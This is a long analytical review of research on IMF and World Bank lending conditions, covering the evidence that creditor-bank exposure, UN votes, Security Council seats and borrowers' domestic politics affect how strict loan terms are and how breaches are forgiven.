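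Exporters lobby too. In May 1998, after the Asian financial crisis, the US agriculture secretary urged Congress to support the IMF's programmes. Asia was buying about 40 percent of American farm exports, and he warned that he could not guarantee credit for Asian buyers without the programmes.

Oatley and Yackee (2004), in *American Interests and IMF Lending*, found that the IMF made larger loans to countries to which US banks were more exposed. Broz and Hawes later found that members of Congress who had received more campaign money from the big international banks were more likely to vote for increases in the IMF's resources in 1983 and 1998, which suggests one way the banks might exert influence. But a country with large foreign debts has a larger financing gap, so a large loan alone is weak evidence of favouritism.

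Breen looked at conditions instead. He reasoned that exposed shareholders want the borrower to keep receiving IMF money, and that each performance criterion adds another way for payments to stop. These shareholders should care much less about structural benchmarks, which are not binding. Large shareholders give way to whichever of them has the most at stake, because each may want the same favour later.

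To test this, Breen counted the performance criteria, including the structural ones that the IMF has since abolished, in 641 letters of intent from 87 countries. Earlier researchers had looked only at the letter that opened each programme, but 480 of Breen's letters came from later reviews, when the IMF can change the terms.

He measured exposure for the five largest shareholders at the time: the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. For banks, he used their claims on the borrowing country, which they reported to the Bank for International Settlements through their central banks. For exporters, he used IMF trade figures. He adjusted each figure for the shareholder's total exposure to the world and took the highest of the five. The most exposed shareholder varied from borrower to borrower.

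A one standard deviation rise in bank exposure was associated with 14.6 percent fewer performance criteria, and a similar rise in exporters' exposure with 12 percent fewer. The average letter contained 9.4 performance criteria, so each reduction equals a little over one condition. The borrower's reserves, external debt and current account made no detectable difference.

The result is suggestive, but the evidence has gaps. Breen lacked bank data for nearly half of his observations, so the bank estimates rest on fewer than 200 letters from about 30 countries. His main models control for income per person but not for the total size of the economy. Banks and exporters do more business with large countries, so exposure may partly reflect a country's general importance, the same ambiguity that affected Stone's early work. When Breen widened the group of creditors to ten countries, he found little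 connection between bank exposure and the size of IMF loans, which fits poorly with Oatley and Yackee's finding.

### When banks want more conditions

Banks do not always want an easier programme. The IMF seldom lends a country in crisis all the money it needs, so it may depend on banks to reschedule old debts or lend more, and banks can ask for something in return. Erica Gould found that programmes involving a debt rescheduling were more likely to contain conditions that favoured banks, and found historical evidence that banks had lobbied for such conditions.

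Loan conditions can also open markets to foreign firms. *Multinational Banks and IMF Conditionality* (Dang and Stone, 2021) found that foreign firms bought many more local banks and other financial companies after an IMF programme required financial reforms. The buyers were overwhelmingly American. In South Korea in 1997, the United States insisted on rapid financial deregulation, and the programme explicitly called for foreigners to buy Korean financial institutions.

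Park and Stone try to reconcile these findings by separating two kinds of lobbying. In ordinary times, banks lobby on banking matters and want specific conditions that help a country repay or let them into its market. When a large borrower is about to collapse, banks contact everyone they can in Washington and press for a rescue. They do not ask for fewer conditions, but the IMF accepts fewer because it has to reach a deal quickly and the borrower knows it.

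American law requires lobbyists to file reports on their work. Park and Stone compared the reports of large US financial firms with the conditions in IMF programmes the following year. Programmes tended to have more conditions after the firms filed more reports about banking, and fewer after they lobbied more overall or lobbied the House of Representatives more. Lobbying by companies outside finance showed no comparable effect.

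Their paper is an unfinished draft with only 67 observations, and the reports cover all lobbying on banking, not just on the IMF. Some of the estimates are too large to believe. By one estimate, an average amount of lobbying on banking would account for 85 extra labour-market conditions, more than four times the total number of conditions on Bangladesh's loan.

If the general pattern holds up, it is compatible with Breen's results. Park and Stone first counted performance criteria together with financial benchmarks. When they replaced the performance criteria with benchmarks on debt, the estimated effect of lobbying about banking was almost identical. This hints that most of the extra conditions were benchmarks. Banks can welcome benchmarks with little risk that a missed one will stop the borrower's money.

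### Borrowers that would separate the explanations

Stone's model fits a lender protecting its money as well as one protecting a friend. Countries that owe the lender a lot but are not its friends, and friends that owe it little, help tell the two motives apart.

| Borrower | Shareholders protect political friends | The IMF protects its own loans | Shareholders protect their banks and exporters |
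|---|---|---|---|
| Owes the IMF a lot, has little foreign business and no powerful friends | Strict | Lenient | Strict |
| Owes foreign banks a lot, owes the IMF little and has no powerful friends | Strict | Strict | Lenient |
| Has powerful friends, but little debt or foreign business | Lenient | Strict | Strict |

Few real borrowers fit a single row. Park and Stone attribute the IMF's leniency towards Russia in the 1990s to American foreign policy and its leniency towards Argentina in 2001 to the exposure of US banks. But the US government had some foreign policy interest and some financial interest in both countries.

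Changes over time may be more revealing, since political support can end in a week while debts take years to repay. If Washington lost interest in a heavily indebted country, Stone would expect the IMF to become stricter soon afterwards, whereas a lender worried about its loans would keep disbursing. If foreign banks had sold their claims on an ally, the ally should lose its protection from enforcement only if the banks were the reason for that protection.

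Breen included both explanations in some of his models, and exposure and US military aid both still mattered. An extra $52 million in military aid was associated with 6.5 percent fewer performance criteria. (His text gives this as 6.5 fewer conditions, but his table of effects shows a percentage.) For IDA, Geginat and Kraay found that a measure of politically motivated aid explained little of the lending, so neither explanation accounts well for IDA lending.

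The remedies also differ. Stone proposes making the IMF independent of its shareholders, which might stop them from using it to rescue their friends or their banks, but the IMF would still have its own loans to protect. Birdsall and colleagues look to debt relief instead, because a lender that has written off its old loans no longer needs to make new ones to protect them.

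## The case that leniency follows economic need and politics inside the borrower

Stone and Breen both explain leniency by the interests the lender's shareholders want to protect. Other researchers explain it by conditions in the borrowing country. In their account, governments miss targets because export prices fall, coalitions collapse, or the programme required more than they could deliver, and the IMF forgives many of these breaches because stopping the money would make things worse. If that is right, governments friendly with the United States get waivers for the same reasons as other borrowers.

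Broken loan terms are too common to be confined to well-connected borrowers. In *Unimplementable by design?*, Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis (2021) traced 668 IMF programmes approved between 1980 and 2009. In 371 of them (56 percent), at least one review came late or never happened, and 241 programmes never resumed.

### Why a lender might be right to forgive

Targets in IMF programmes rest on forecasts, which are sometimes wrong. Suppose IMF staff expect Arden, the invented borrower, to earn $2 billion from copper exports in the first year. The price falls by a tenth, so Arden earns $1.8 billion and ends the year with reserves of $3.8 billion, short of the $4 billion target, even though the government has done everything it said it would. If the IMF strictly enforces the target and withholds the next $400 million, it prolongs the shortage that the loan is meant to fix, because reserves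 stay at $3.8 billion instead of rising to $4.2 billion.

The IMF's guidelines allow for this because they base waivers on whether the programme can still succeed, if necessary after corrective action, not on whether the government deserves punishment. A lender that never granted waivers would have to set targets that borrowers could meet even in a bad year, and those targets would be very easy to meet in a good one.

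The IMF also accepts that it may be partly at fault. Its *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) examined the design and performance of programmes under way between September 2011 and the end of 2017. Reinsberg and colleagues report that the Executive Board, responding to a 2018 review of conditionality, noted that programmes underestimated the political difficulty of reform and asked for more realistic timetables.

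An older IMF study, by Mecagni, found 51 interruptions in 36 programmes for low-income countries between 1986 and 1994. In 33 cases the government had let its policies slip, in ten it had broken down so badly that the programme could not continue, and in eight it disagreed with the IMF about what to do next. Mecagni traced the slippages to political events, economic shocks and natural disasters.

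All this justifies having waivers, but it doesn't show that the IMF grants them evenly. Two countries facing the same copper price and the same shortfall could still get different decisions on a waiver.

### What predicts reform at the World Bank

The best-known evidence that domestic politics decides whether a programme succeeds comes from the World Bank. Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, started with 272 of the Bank's adjustment loans (loans for policy reform) completed between 1980 and 1995. They had political data for 220 and nearly complete data for 182.

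The study judged each loan by the verdict of the Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the board, not the managers who made the loans. The evaluators asked whether reform had actually happened, so a loan could fail even if the government had met a string of trivial conditions. By this standard, 36 percent of the 182 loans failed.

| Average or share | Successful loans | Failed loans |
|---|---|---|
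| Government came to power by election | 50% | 32% |
| Government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Loan size | $160 million | $153 million |
| Staff weeks spent preparing the loan | 141 | 128 |
| Staff weeks spent supervising it | 69 | 101 |

Loan size and conditions were almost the same whether reform succeeded or failed, but the borrowers' politics differed a good deal. Dollar and Svensson estimated that a newly elected government had about a 95 percent chance of success, compared with about 65 percent for an authoritarian leader who had already been in power for 13 years. Political instability and deep ethnic divisions also lowered the odds.

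The loans that World Bank staff supervise most closely tend to do worse, probably because staff spend more time on loans that are already in trouble. Dollar and Svensson used a two-stage method to separate this explanation from the possibility that supervision itself might harm loans.

1. They predicted how much staff time each loan would get from facts such as the borrower's region, income and population, which affect how the Bank allocates staff but seemed to have no effect of their own on reform.
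2. They tested whether this predicted staff time, which does not respond to trouble in a particular loan, was related to success.

The link with supervision disappeared, and so did a weaker, positive link with preparation. Dollar and Svensson concluded that donors should look for governments that already want to reform, because extra conditions and staff will not make a government want to.

Dollar and Svensson's conclusion about politics is better supported than their conclusion about the Bank. The two-stage estimates are about three times less precise than the simple ones, so they could easily miss a moderate effect of staff work. Dollar and Svensson also dropped the number of conditions from the main analysis once it showed no link with success, and never tested it with the two-stage method. Even the political result is modest, since political factors alone predicted the outcome correctly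 for 75 percent of loans, while guessing "success" every time would have been right for 64 percent.

A larger problem is that the study explains reform but offers little on payment. Zambia received four adjustment loans in the 1980s, worth $212 million in all. The evaluators judged three of them failures, yet the Bank cancelled less than 2 percent of the money. Zambia's politics may explain why it did not reform, but they cannot explain why the Bank kept paying. Dollar and Svensson report that the Bank paid out almost all adjustment loans in full, whether or not the borrower met the conditions.

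Dollar and Svensson look for that explanation inside the aid agencies. Managers are under pressure to spend their allotted funds, and most will have moved to another job by the time anyone evaluates the result. Dollar and Svensson also accept that donors favour political friends when first deciding whom to help. But their regressions include no measure of political ties, so they cannot show whether donors favour friends again after a breach.

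### The same question at the IMF

Ivanova, Mayer and colleagues (2001) studied the question for IMF programmes in *What Determines the Success or Failure of Fund-Supported Programs?* They built new measures of programme outcomes, including how often major interruptions occurred and how fully borrowers complied with their conditions. In a result close to Dollar and Svensson's, they found that politics inside the borrower accounted for failure, while the IMF's effort and the structure of its conditions made no material difference.

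A later version, *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?* (Mourmouras, Ivanova and colleagues, 2003), named the political obstacles: strong special interests, instability, a weak bureaucracy and ethnic or linguistic divisions. Reinsberg and colleagues describe their programme breakdown rate of 56 percent over three decades as consistent with what Ivanova and colleagues found over a much shorter period.

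Both versions appeared as IMF working papers, and their conclusion is convenient for the IMF because it puts the blame on borrowers. That is no reason to dismiss it, particularly as research on the World Bank had reached much the same result. The next argument comes from outsiders, who blame the IMF instead.

### Programmes that ask for too much

Reinsberg and colleagues argue that many IMF programmes are impossible to carry out from the start. The IMF's official historian remarked that nobody expected Indonesia to keep all of its promises under a loan with 117 conditions.

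The researchers trace the problem to how the IMF writes its programmes. The regional department, which usually knows the country best, writes the first draft. Other departments, which specialise in particular policies or enforce common standards, can then amend it, and each adds conditions it cares about. The regional staff tend to give way because taking a dispute to senior management would look bad. If the programme collapses, the people who overloaded it suffer very little. A former head of IMF missions told the researchers that failure only slightly damaged anyone's reputation.

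To test the argument, Reinsberg and colleagues counted the binding conditions in the first year of each programme and identified which programmes were permanently interrupted. They controlled for the economy, domestic politics, shocks and the borrower's history with the IMF. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of conditions raised the likelihood of permanent interruption by at least 2.4 percent.

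That estimate might be misleading if the IMF gives more conditions to governments it already distrusts. So they also compared countries that usually get many conditions with countries that usually get few, as the total number of IMF borrowers rose and fell. The same increase raised the likelihood by at least 11.5 percent under this method. The two figures differ widely, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The political scientists Copelovitch and Powers have also questioned how reliably anyone can count conditions.

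Why would the number of conditions matter here when Dollar and Svensson found no sign that it did? Part of the answer may be simple arithmetic. Suppose a government has a 5 percent chance of missing any one binding condition without getting a waiver, and that the misses are independent of one another. The chance that it trips on at least one of *n* conditions is

1 − 0.95^*n*.

If an equally diligent government has an independent 5 percent chance of missing each condition, its chance of missing at least one is 23 percent with five conditions, 40 percent with ten and 64 percent with twenty. Dollar and Svensson's evaluators asked whether a country had reformed overall, so one missed condition did not necessarily count as failure, whereas at the IMF it could stop loan payments.

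In *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis extended the record to 763 programmes approved between 1980 and 2015. They counted 512 with an interruption, of which 291 never resumed. The study covers only 95 more programmes than their first but counts 141 more interruptions, which suggests that they reclassified some of the earlier programmes. The share of programmes counted as interrupted evidently depends on who codes them and how.

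This time they separated numerical targets from structural conditions, which require a particular reform. Numerical targets had no detectable effect on interruptions, but structural conditions had a large one. As the number of structural conditions rose from zero to 43, the most in any programme, the predicted chance of an interruption rose from 40.4 percent to 88.8 percent. Few programmes come near 43, so the effect of adding a single structural condition, about 5 percent, is a more useful figure. Interruptions were most likely where the IMF demanded privatisation, an end to price controls or changes in the public sector. Those reforms take something away from groups that can fight back, and they are harder for a government to reverse later than a spending cut.

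Programmes with more structural conditions also received more waivers, which is the most direct evidence in either study that leniency can come from bad design. Timothy Geithner, who once ran the department that polices the IMF's programmes and later became US Treasury secretary, asked whether the IMF had been both too tough and too accommodating, first demanding unrealistic reforms and then tolerating the inevitable failure. Governments that expect this have little reason to argue over the terms, because they can sign, take the first payment and expect the IMF to excuse the failures that follow.

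IMF staff told Reinsberg and colleagues that they do not pad programmes on purpose. The results do not depend on whether they do.

### What an interruption costs the borrower

The larger study also points to a reason for IMF leniency unrelated to friendship. Investors treat an IMF programme as a sign that a government's policies are sound, so its collapse may alarm them. When a programme broke down permanently, the country's credit rating among institutional investors fell by an average of 1.77 points, or about 27 percent of a standard deviation. Temporary interruptions had no detectable effect.

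Reinsberg and colleagues also looked at 30 emerging economies' monthly bond spreads, the extra interest a government pays compared with the United States. Spreads rose after an interruption, but the effect was weak and soon faded.

They describe the result as a dependency trap. An overloaded programme fails, investors lose confidence, private credit becomes more expensive, and the government has to go back to the IMF, which asks for still more reforms. Repeat borrowing is common. Countries in their data had six programmes each on average, and Kenya, Malawi, Mauritania and Senegal had 13 each. But they relied on earlier research for the claim that more expensive credit sends governments back to the IMF and did not test it, and a country with chronic economic problems might keep returning anyway.

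If they are right about investors, a waiver that keeps a programme going spares the borrower a real loss. This is why they advise the IMF to be more accommodating. Stone would reply that investors value the IMF's approval only because the IMF sometimes withholds it.

### Staff who trust some governments more than others

The argument so far explains why the IMF forgives so much. It can also explain some unequal treatment, because IMF staff must judge whether a government means what it says and may find some governments easier to believe.

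Chwieroth (2014) argues in *Professional ties that bind* that this judgement depends partly on where IMF staff and the borrower's officials studied. Many IMF economists trained in British and American economics departments, where they learned similar ideas about sensible policy. If the borrower's officials had a similar education, the staff can assume that they want roughly the same things. Otherwise, the staff may try to limit the officials' discretion with more binding conditions.

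To test this, Chwieroth collected data on the educational backgrounds of more than 200 IMF staff and more than 400 officials from developing countries, and examined 81 loans to 22 countries between 1983 and 1998. Programmes contained more performance criteria where professional ties were weak, but were no more lenient where ties were strong. Chwieroth suggests that staff worry that even a government they like may be tempted to break its promises once it has the money.

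This makes treatment uneven even when the US Treasury does not intervene. But Chwieroth found only extra strictness towards strangers, and only in the terms of new loans. He did not study waivers. Staff judgement could plausibly matter there too, because the staff recommend waivers to the board and have to decide whether a government's corrective action is sincere. Stephen Nelson, whom Chwieroth cites, goes further and argues that the IMF favours officials who share its outlook.

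Chwieroth also accepts that powerful states interfere. He thinks they do so informally while a loan is under negotiation, and that the staff have the most freedom when those states disagree.

### Why friends might still be forgiven more often

Domestic politics, shocks and overloaded programmes explain very well why so many borrowers break their terms, but they don't explain why the IMF would forgive a breach more readily when the borrower has close ties to the United States.

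People who doubt that strategic importance brings leniency can point to Reinsberg and colleagues, who found no significant link between permanent interruptions of IMF programs and UN voting alignment, a Security Council seat or the exposure of large countries' banks. Their larger study also found no link with UN votes or Council seats. They suggest that geopolitics may affect a loan's terms more than what happens afterwards. Bank exposure was associated with more binding conditions at the start, the opposite of what Breen found. Reinsberg and colleagues think this exposure may indicate where the IMF needed safeguards.

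These results are weaker evidence against favouritism than they appear, because an interruption occurs only when a borrower breaks its terms and the IMF declines to waive the breach. For example, an ordinary borrower might break its terms at 50 of 100 reviews and get 10 waivers, while an important borrower, expecting leniency, might break them at 80 and get 40. Each would have 40 interruptions, even though the IMF waived a fifth of the ordinary borrower's breaches and half of the important borrower's.

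Both studies also control for waivers, which removes much of the effect of favouritism if it works through waivers. The estimates for Security Council members suggest fewer interruptions, but the margin of error is wide enough to be consistent with either a useful favour or none. Stone expects favouritism to show in how long a suspension lasts, which neither study measures.

Reinsberg and colleagues themselves found signs that a borrower's importance matters. The link between too many conditions and permanent failure held only for loans that the IMF had been slow to approve, and only when the G7 governments, the leading industrial democracies, were relatively divided. They take fast approval as a sign that management thought the borrower important, and agreement within the G7 as a sign that shareholders could control the staff. They suggest that in both situations somebody powerful may have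 stepped in to rescue an overloaded programme, perhaps with waivers. Both measures are indirect, since fast approval may just mean that the borrower was desperate, and agreement within the G7 varies by year rather than by borrower. Still, one of the former officials they interviewed said that management usually signs off on a programme without many questions unless the programme is important.

Those who stress domestic causes can best reply that governments close to Washington differ from other borrowers in ways that would earn them leniency even without those ties. They may employ more economists with American degrees, whose promises IMF staff find easier to believe. Some are large enough that their collapse would hurt their neighbours, which the IMF has a duty to consider. Others are fighting wars, which is a good reason to miss a budget target.

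Economic need and domestic politics could plausibly explain leniency toward long-standing allies. They work much less well for a temporary member of the Security Council, because winning a seat does not change the competence of a country's finance ministry. If such a country gets easier treatment only while it holds the seat, need and domestic politics are poor explanations. The cleanest test of forgiveness would start with borrowers that have already broken their terms and compare what the lender did next. Christopher Kilby attempted roughly this with the World Bank's disbursements.

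## Do important borrowers get easier conditions?

A lender can go easy on an important borrower by asking for less when it writes the loan, as well as by forgiving a breach later. Dreher and colleagues recount that officials at Japan's finance ministry thought the IMF had asked less of Greece, which it seemed to treat more gently than it had treated Thailand and Indonesia a decade earlier. Most researchers who have counted the IMF's conditions have concluded that it asks less of politically favoured countries. But they disagree about how to identify those countries and about who is favouring them, and a count of conditions may be a poor guide to how strict a loan is.

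### What UN votes and American aid predict

In *Independent Actor or Agent?*, Dreher and Jensen collected 206 letters of intent that 38 countries sent to the IMF between 1997 and 2003. They counted the conditions in each letter, more than 22 on average, and compared the total with how often the country had recently voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly. Their method compares each country with itself at other times rather than with other countries.

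Countries received fewer IMF conditions when they voted with the United States more often, and the difference was larger in the six months before an election. Governments like to spend freely then, so a lender that cared only about the economy would tighten its terms for everyone. The IMF did set more conditions before elections, but the increase was smaller for countries that voted with the United States. Dreher and Jensen suspect that the IMF was trying not to endanger friendly governments.

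The size of the effect is uncertain. Dreher and Jensen write that a country that went from never voting with the United States to always doing so would receive about three fewer conditions. But they used a Poisson regression, a method for counts in which a coefficient normally stands for a proportional change, and they seem to have read their coefficients as numbers of conditions. If three is a number of conditions, a borrower that voted with the United States ten percentage points more often would avoid only 0.3 of a condition out of 22. If it is the raw coefficient, the same borrower would avoid about a quarter of them, since 1 − *e*^−0.3 is 0.26. Their larger sample also has only 139 observations, and the estimates that include every economic control use even fewer.

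The effect appeared only in structural benchmarks. Voting made no difference to the number of performance criteria, which are the conditions that can stop a payment if missed. Dreher and Jensen point out that nearly every programme contains some performance criteria, so their number varies less. The IMF could still set easier targets for a friendly government, but Dreher and Jensen had no data on that.

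Stone measured the breadth of a programme instead. He sorted the IMF's conditions in 96 countries between 1992 and 2002 into 19 policy areas, such as domestic credit, foreign arrears and privatisation, and counted how many areas the IMF was due to test at each review. The average was six. He left out prior actions, which governments take to get the loan, because he wanted to study what governments promised to do later.

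He first estimated how likely each country was to apply for a programme and how likely the IMF was to approve one. He then used those probabilities, along with other facts about the country, to explain the breadth of its conditions. Countries that received American aid were 39 percent more likely to win approval. Neither aid from other rich countries nor UN votes had a detectable effect on approval. UN votes also did not predict the breadth of conditions, which is hard to reconcile with Dreher and Jensen's result for much the same years.

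American aid did predict breadth, but only for borrowers in a weak position. For a country with average administrative capacity, Stone's estimates imply that one more unit of aid changes the logarithm of the expected number of policy areas by

0.002 − 0.000014*T* − 0.000027*D* − 0.000043*S*.

*T* is trade as a percentage of national income, *D* is debt service as a percentage of exports, and *S* is the percentage of foreign debt that falls due within a year. For the average borrower, with *T* at 67, *D* at 18 and *S* at 10, the terms almost cancel, so aid has little effect on the number of policy areas. For a more exposed country, with values of 100, 30 and 20, the sum is about −0.001, so more aid means fewer policy areas. In well-run but highly vulnerable states, a one-standard-deviation increase in aid cut the number of areas by a third. In the least vulnerable countries with weak administrations,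 more aid went with about 20 percent more areas, though few programmes fell into that group.

Vulnerability made no difference among countries that received no American aid. Stone predicted this result on the assumption that borrowers save their influence in Washington for emergencies.

A more innocent explanation is that a country that gets a lot of American money has a smaller financing gap, so it may need a less sweeping programme, especially in a crisis. Stone also compares mostly different countries, and aid recipients may differ from the rest in ways he did not measure. He replies that an unmeasured difference could explain his result only if it mattered only when a country was vulnerable. That is a fair point, but the smaller financing gap would be such a difference.

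Stone's figure for approvals is less secure than his result for breadth. It comes from a statistical model that tries to separate a country's decision to apply from the IMF's decision to approve. Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, quote a later warning from Stone that such models often give different answers when researchers change the specification.

Domestic politics also affected the terms. In Stone's estimates, more democratic countries faced conditions in fewer policy areas, each extra party in a governing coalition reduced the number of areas by about 2 percent, and countries in sub-Saharan Africa had 21 percent fewer than others. The IMF seems to ask less of governments that would struggle to meet more conditions, as scholars who emphasize borrowers' domestic politics would expect. These differences are smaller than the largest effect of American aid, but they apply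 to many more countries.

### Why a seat on the Security Council is better evidence

A change in a country's UN votes may have the same cause as a change in its loan terms. Suppose a reforming government replaces a hostile one. It votes with Washington more often and appoints a finance minister whom IMF staff trust, so they write a shorter list of conditions. The votes would predict the shorter list even if no American official had intervened. Some states also vote with the United States because Washington can credibly threaten to cut their aid, according to research by Carter and Stone cited in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics* (Copelovitch and Powers 2021).

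A temporary seat on the Security Council largely avoids these problems. Because members rotate and terms are fixed, the seat changes how much a country's vote is worth without changing who runs its finance ministry. Earlier work by Dreher and his co-authors found that the extra benefits from the IMF disappeared when the term ended, as one would expect if the shareholders were paying for the vote.

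Dreher and colleagues estimated, in simplified notation,

conditions = *a* + *b* × seat + *c* × controls + error,

where *seat* is one if the programme began while the country counted as a Council member and zero otherwise. Each country has its own *a*, so *b* measures the difference between a country's programmes with a seat and its own programmes without one. Kenya shows how this works. Its programmes of 1993, 2000 and 2003 averaged 4.75, 3.75 and 5.25 conditions a quarter, or 4.6 overall. Its 1996 programme, which counts as a Council programme, averaged two. Kenya's own contribution to *b*, ignoring the controls, is therefore about −2.6.

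The full sample covers up to 314 programmes in 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Dreher and colleagues added up the conditions the IMF's database lists as tested in each quarter, then divided the total by the length of the programme. Countries without a Council seat averaged 8.3 conditions, and Council members averaged 6.6. Controlling for country baselines and economic factors widened the gap to about two and a half conditions, or 30 percent.

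The estimate is probably less precise than it looks. In one model, the 95 percent confidence interval runs only from 2.7 to 3.1 fewer conditions, which is suspiciously narrow given that the effect barely meets the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance in some of the paper's other models. Readers can be fairly confident that Council members had fewer conditions, but the 30 percent figure is best treated as approximate.

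Dreher and colleagues also found that Council members received fewer conditions even after adjusting for American aid and loan size. This counts against the innocent explanation for Stone's result, which is that members receive more American aid, so they borrow less from the IMF and get fewer conditions because their loans are smaller. American aid itself had no consistent effect on the number of conditions, although Dreher and colleagues did not test whether it mattered more in vulnerable countries.

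The reduction was most reliable for prior actions, which a study that leaves them out, as Stone's does, would miss entirely. There was also good evidence of fewer performance criteria, provided the sample was large enough, and weaker evidence of fewer structural benchmarks. This is nearly the reverse of what Dreher and Jensen found, and a more valuable favour for the borrower. (Breen, who looked at financial exposure, also found the reduction in performance criteria.)

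The result held up best for the IMF's cheap loans to low-income countries. For its ordinary loans, the result was no longer statistically significant when the sample was limited to programmes with complete data. Dreher and colleagues suggest that a poor country's government may care more about foreign exchange than about a distant security question, which would make its vote cheap to buy.

Council membership had little effect on the total number of policy areas covered. Members' programmes covered 9.3 areas and other programmes 10.2, a gap that could easily be chance. Members' performance criteria covered about 1.5 fewer areas, against an average of 7.3. The conditions most often missing concerned debt, foreign reserves, lending to the government and price controls. But members had more conditions on the public sector. Dreher and colleagues wonder whether governments accept those more readily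 because compliance is harder for outsiders to check.

#### Kenya and Zimbabwe

Dreher and colleagues cite Kenya as an example of a country trading votes for easier loan conditions. Kenya had to complete only two prior actions to get its 1996 loan, and while on the UN Security Council it voted with the United States, Britain and France on 126 of 127 resolutions. Those three countries disagreed among themselves on the remaining resolution.

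The Kenyan example is weaker than it sounds. Kenya's programme began in March 1996, and the General Assembly did not elect Kenya to the Security Council until October. Dreher and colleagues count Kenya as a member because they include the year of the election, but the IMF had settled those two prior actions seven months before the vote. Kenya's voting record was not unusual either. Dreher and colleagues list only seven of the 127 resolutions on which even China abstained.

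Zimbabwe, which sat on the Council in 1991 and 1992, fits better. In April 1991, when it was not negotiating with the IMF, it voted against an American-backed resolution on the repression of Iraq's Kurds. By the second half of 1992 it was seeking a loan, and it voted with the United States on two resolutions about Iraq, on 26 August and 2 October. Its loan began between the two votes, on 11 September. Zimbabwe had to complete two prior actions, compared with about eight for the average borrower. The rest of its programme was ordinary, at 8.25 conditions a quarter.

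The journalist John Pilger reported that the United States had threatened Zimbabwe with tougher IMF terms if it voted against American wishes. John Bolton, who ran the State Department's office for international organisations at the time, told Dreher and colleagues that the United States applied political pressure over important resolutions, but he did not recall using the IMF for this.

#### What the seat leaves open

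The IMF's database did not record when each condition entered a programme, so a low count might mean that the IMF asked for little at the start or that it dropped conditions later. A three-year programme can also outlast a borrower's Council seat, in which case the count mixes conditions the IMF set during the borrower's membership with those it set afterwards.

A Council seat may also change which countries borrow. It could help a country get a loan that the IMF would otherwise have refused, or lead a fairly healthy country to ask for one it would not normally seek. Healthy borrowers need fewer reforms, so their programmes might carry fewer conditions even without favourable treatment. Country baselines do not solve this, because the same country may be healthier when it borrows with a seat than when it borrows without one. The economic controls help, but they capture only part of a country's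 health.

Finally, the link between a Council seat and easier loan conditions does not show which governments are buying influence. Dreher and colleagues think the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain all want influence on the Council and can share the cost by lending through the IMF. The evidence fits that explanation as well as it fits one in which the United States acts alone.

### World Bank staff who may not need to be told

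The same question is easier to study at the World Bank in one respect, because a shorter list of prior actions means easier terms rather than lax enforcement of hard ones. A borrower completes these actions before the board approves a policy loan, and staff rarely ask for a waiver.

For years nobody outside the Bank could compare these lists because the Bank did not publish them together. Through a formal request for information, Clark and Dolan obtained a database covering policy loans from 2005 to October 2018. Their simplest comparison uses 595 loans.

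Clark and Dolan measured closeness to the United States by UN votes, but in a more refined way than Dreher and Jensen. The raw percentage of votes on which a country agrees with the United States can change because the General Assembly votes on different topics. Suppose a country agrees with the United States on 60 percent of arms control resolutions and 10 percent of Middle East resolutions. If the year's votes are split evenly between the two topics, overall agreement is 35 percent. If four-fifths of the next year's votes concern the Middle East, it drops to 20 percent, even though the country's positions have not changed. Clark and Dolan used a measure by Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten that gives every country a position on a scale, called its ideal point, and allows for the changing agenda. They included only votes that the American government considers important.

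When a country moved one standard deviation further from the United States, its next loan had about 5 percent more prior actions, covering about 10 percent more policy areas. Moving from the smallest distance in the data to the largest would mean 30 percent more prior actions and about 60 percent more policy areas. A typical loan had seven or eight prior actions in the later years, so a 5 percent increase is less than half of one action. Clark and Dolan say these effects "clearly matter for borrowers", which might be true of the larger ones.

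The result for the number of prior actions is also fragile. Clark and Dolan estimated missing economic data for many countries. When they dropped the incomplete cases, which made up more than 40 percent of the sample, the effect was no longer significant. It also lost significance when they adjusted separately for each year. The result for policy areas held up in both checks, so it deserves more weight.

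The wording of the conditions also differed. Conditions for countries politically close to the United States more often included words such as "published" and "management", while those for more distant countries more often included "law" and "budget". Publishing a plan is usually easier than passing a law, so the closer countries may have received easier conditions. But this comparison only covers word frequencies, and passing a trivial law can be easier than carrying out a management plan.

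A Security Council seat made no detectable difference to the conditions on World Bank loans, nor did American aid or a seat on the Bank's own board. If borrowers were trading votes for easier terms, Council members should have got the easiest. Clark and Dolan considered whether these countries might be saving their influence for the IMF, where conditions hurt more, but found no effect even for loans to countries without an IMF programme.

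The interviewees did not remember any bargaining either. A former acting US director at the World Bank said that ambassadors sometimes got in touch while an IMF agreement was pending, but could not recall any country asking for fewer conditions from the Bank.

Clark and Dolan therefore argue that the staff give the United States what it wants without being asked, and suggest two reasons, which may both be true.

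Bank staff may deliberately go easier on important borrowers. The Bank's arm for the poorest countries has to ask donors for money every three years, and the United States is the Bank's largest shareholder. Congress distrusts policy loans. Since 1983 it has required an annual briefing on how countries vote at the UN, and it has passed laws requiring the US director to oppose certain loans. Staff who know this might take extra care with a loan to a country Congress dislikes and hurry through one to a country it favours. Officials thought colleagues were unlikely to remove conditions on purpose, but found it plausible that staff would speed up a loan for a preferred borrower and ask for less in the process.

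Or the Bank's staff may see the world as American officials do. US citizens made up a quarter of the staff between 2006 and 2015, while Indians, the next largest group, made up 6 percent. If staff and American diplomats trust the same governments for the same reasons, those governments will get shorter lists of conditions even if no one at the Bank considers what Washington wants.

This account is plausible, but Clark and Dolan worked it out after seeing their results. Their interviews do little to confirm it, because every official they spoke to was surprised by the main finding. Clark and Dolan take the surprise as a sign that the influence is indirect or unconscious, but officials would have been just as surprised if there were no influence. Governments that vote with the United States may also share the Bank's ideas about policy, and may have carried out many of the reforms before they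 apply. When Clark and Dolan adjusted for how far each government favoured free-market economics, UN votes still predicted shorter lists of conditions. However, the adjustment relied on a single ideology score per country, from an earlier period, and Clark and Dolan had to drop their country baselines to use it.

If they are right, outsiders who look for favouritism by searching for direct requests from the Treasury will miss some of it. Stone's proposal to make the IMF more independent would also achieve less than he hopes, at least if the Bank copied it, because staff who share a shareholder's views will act on them even without supervision.

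### Is it really the United States?

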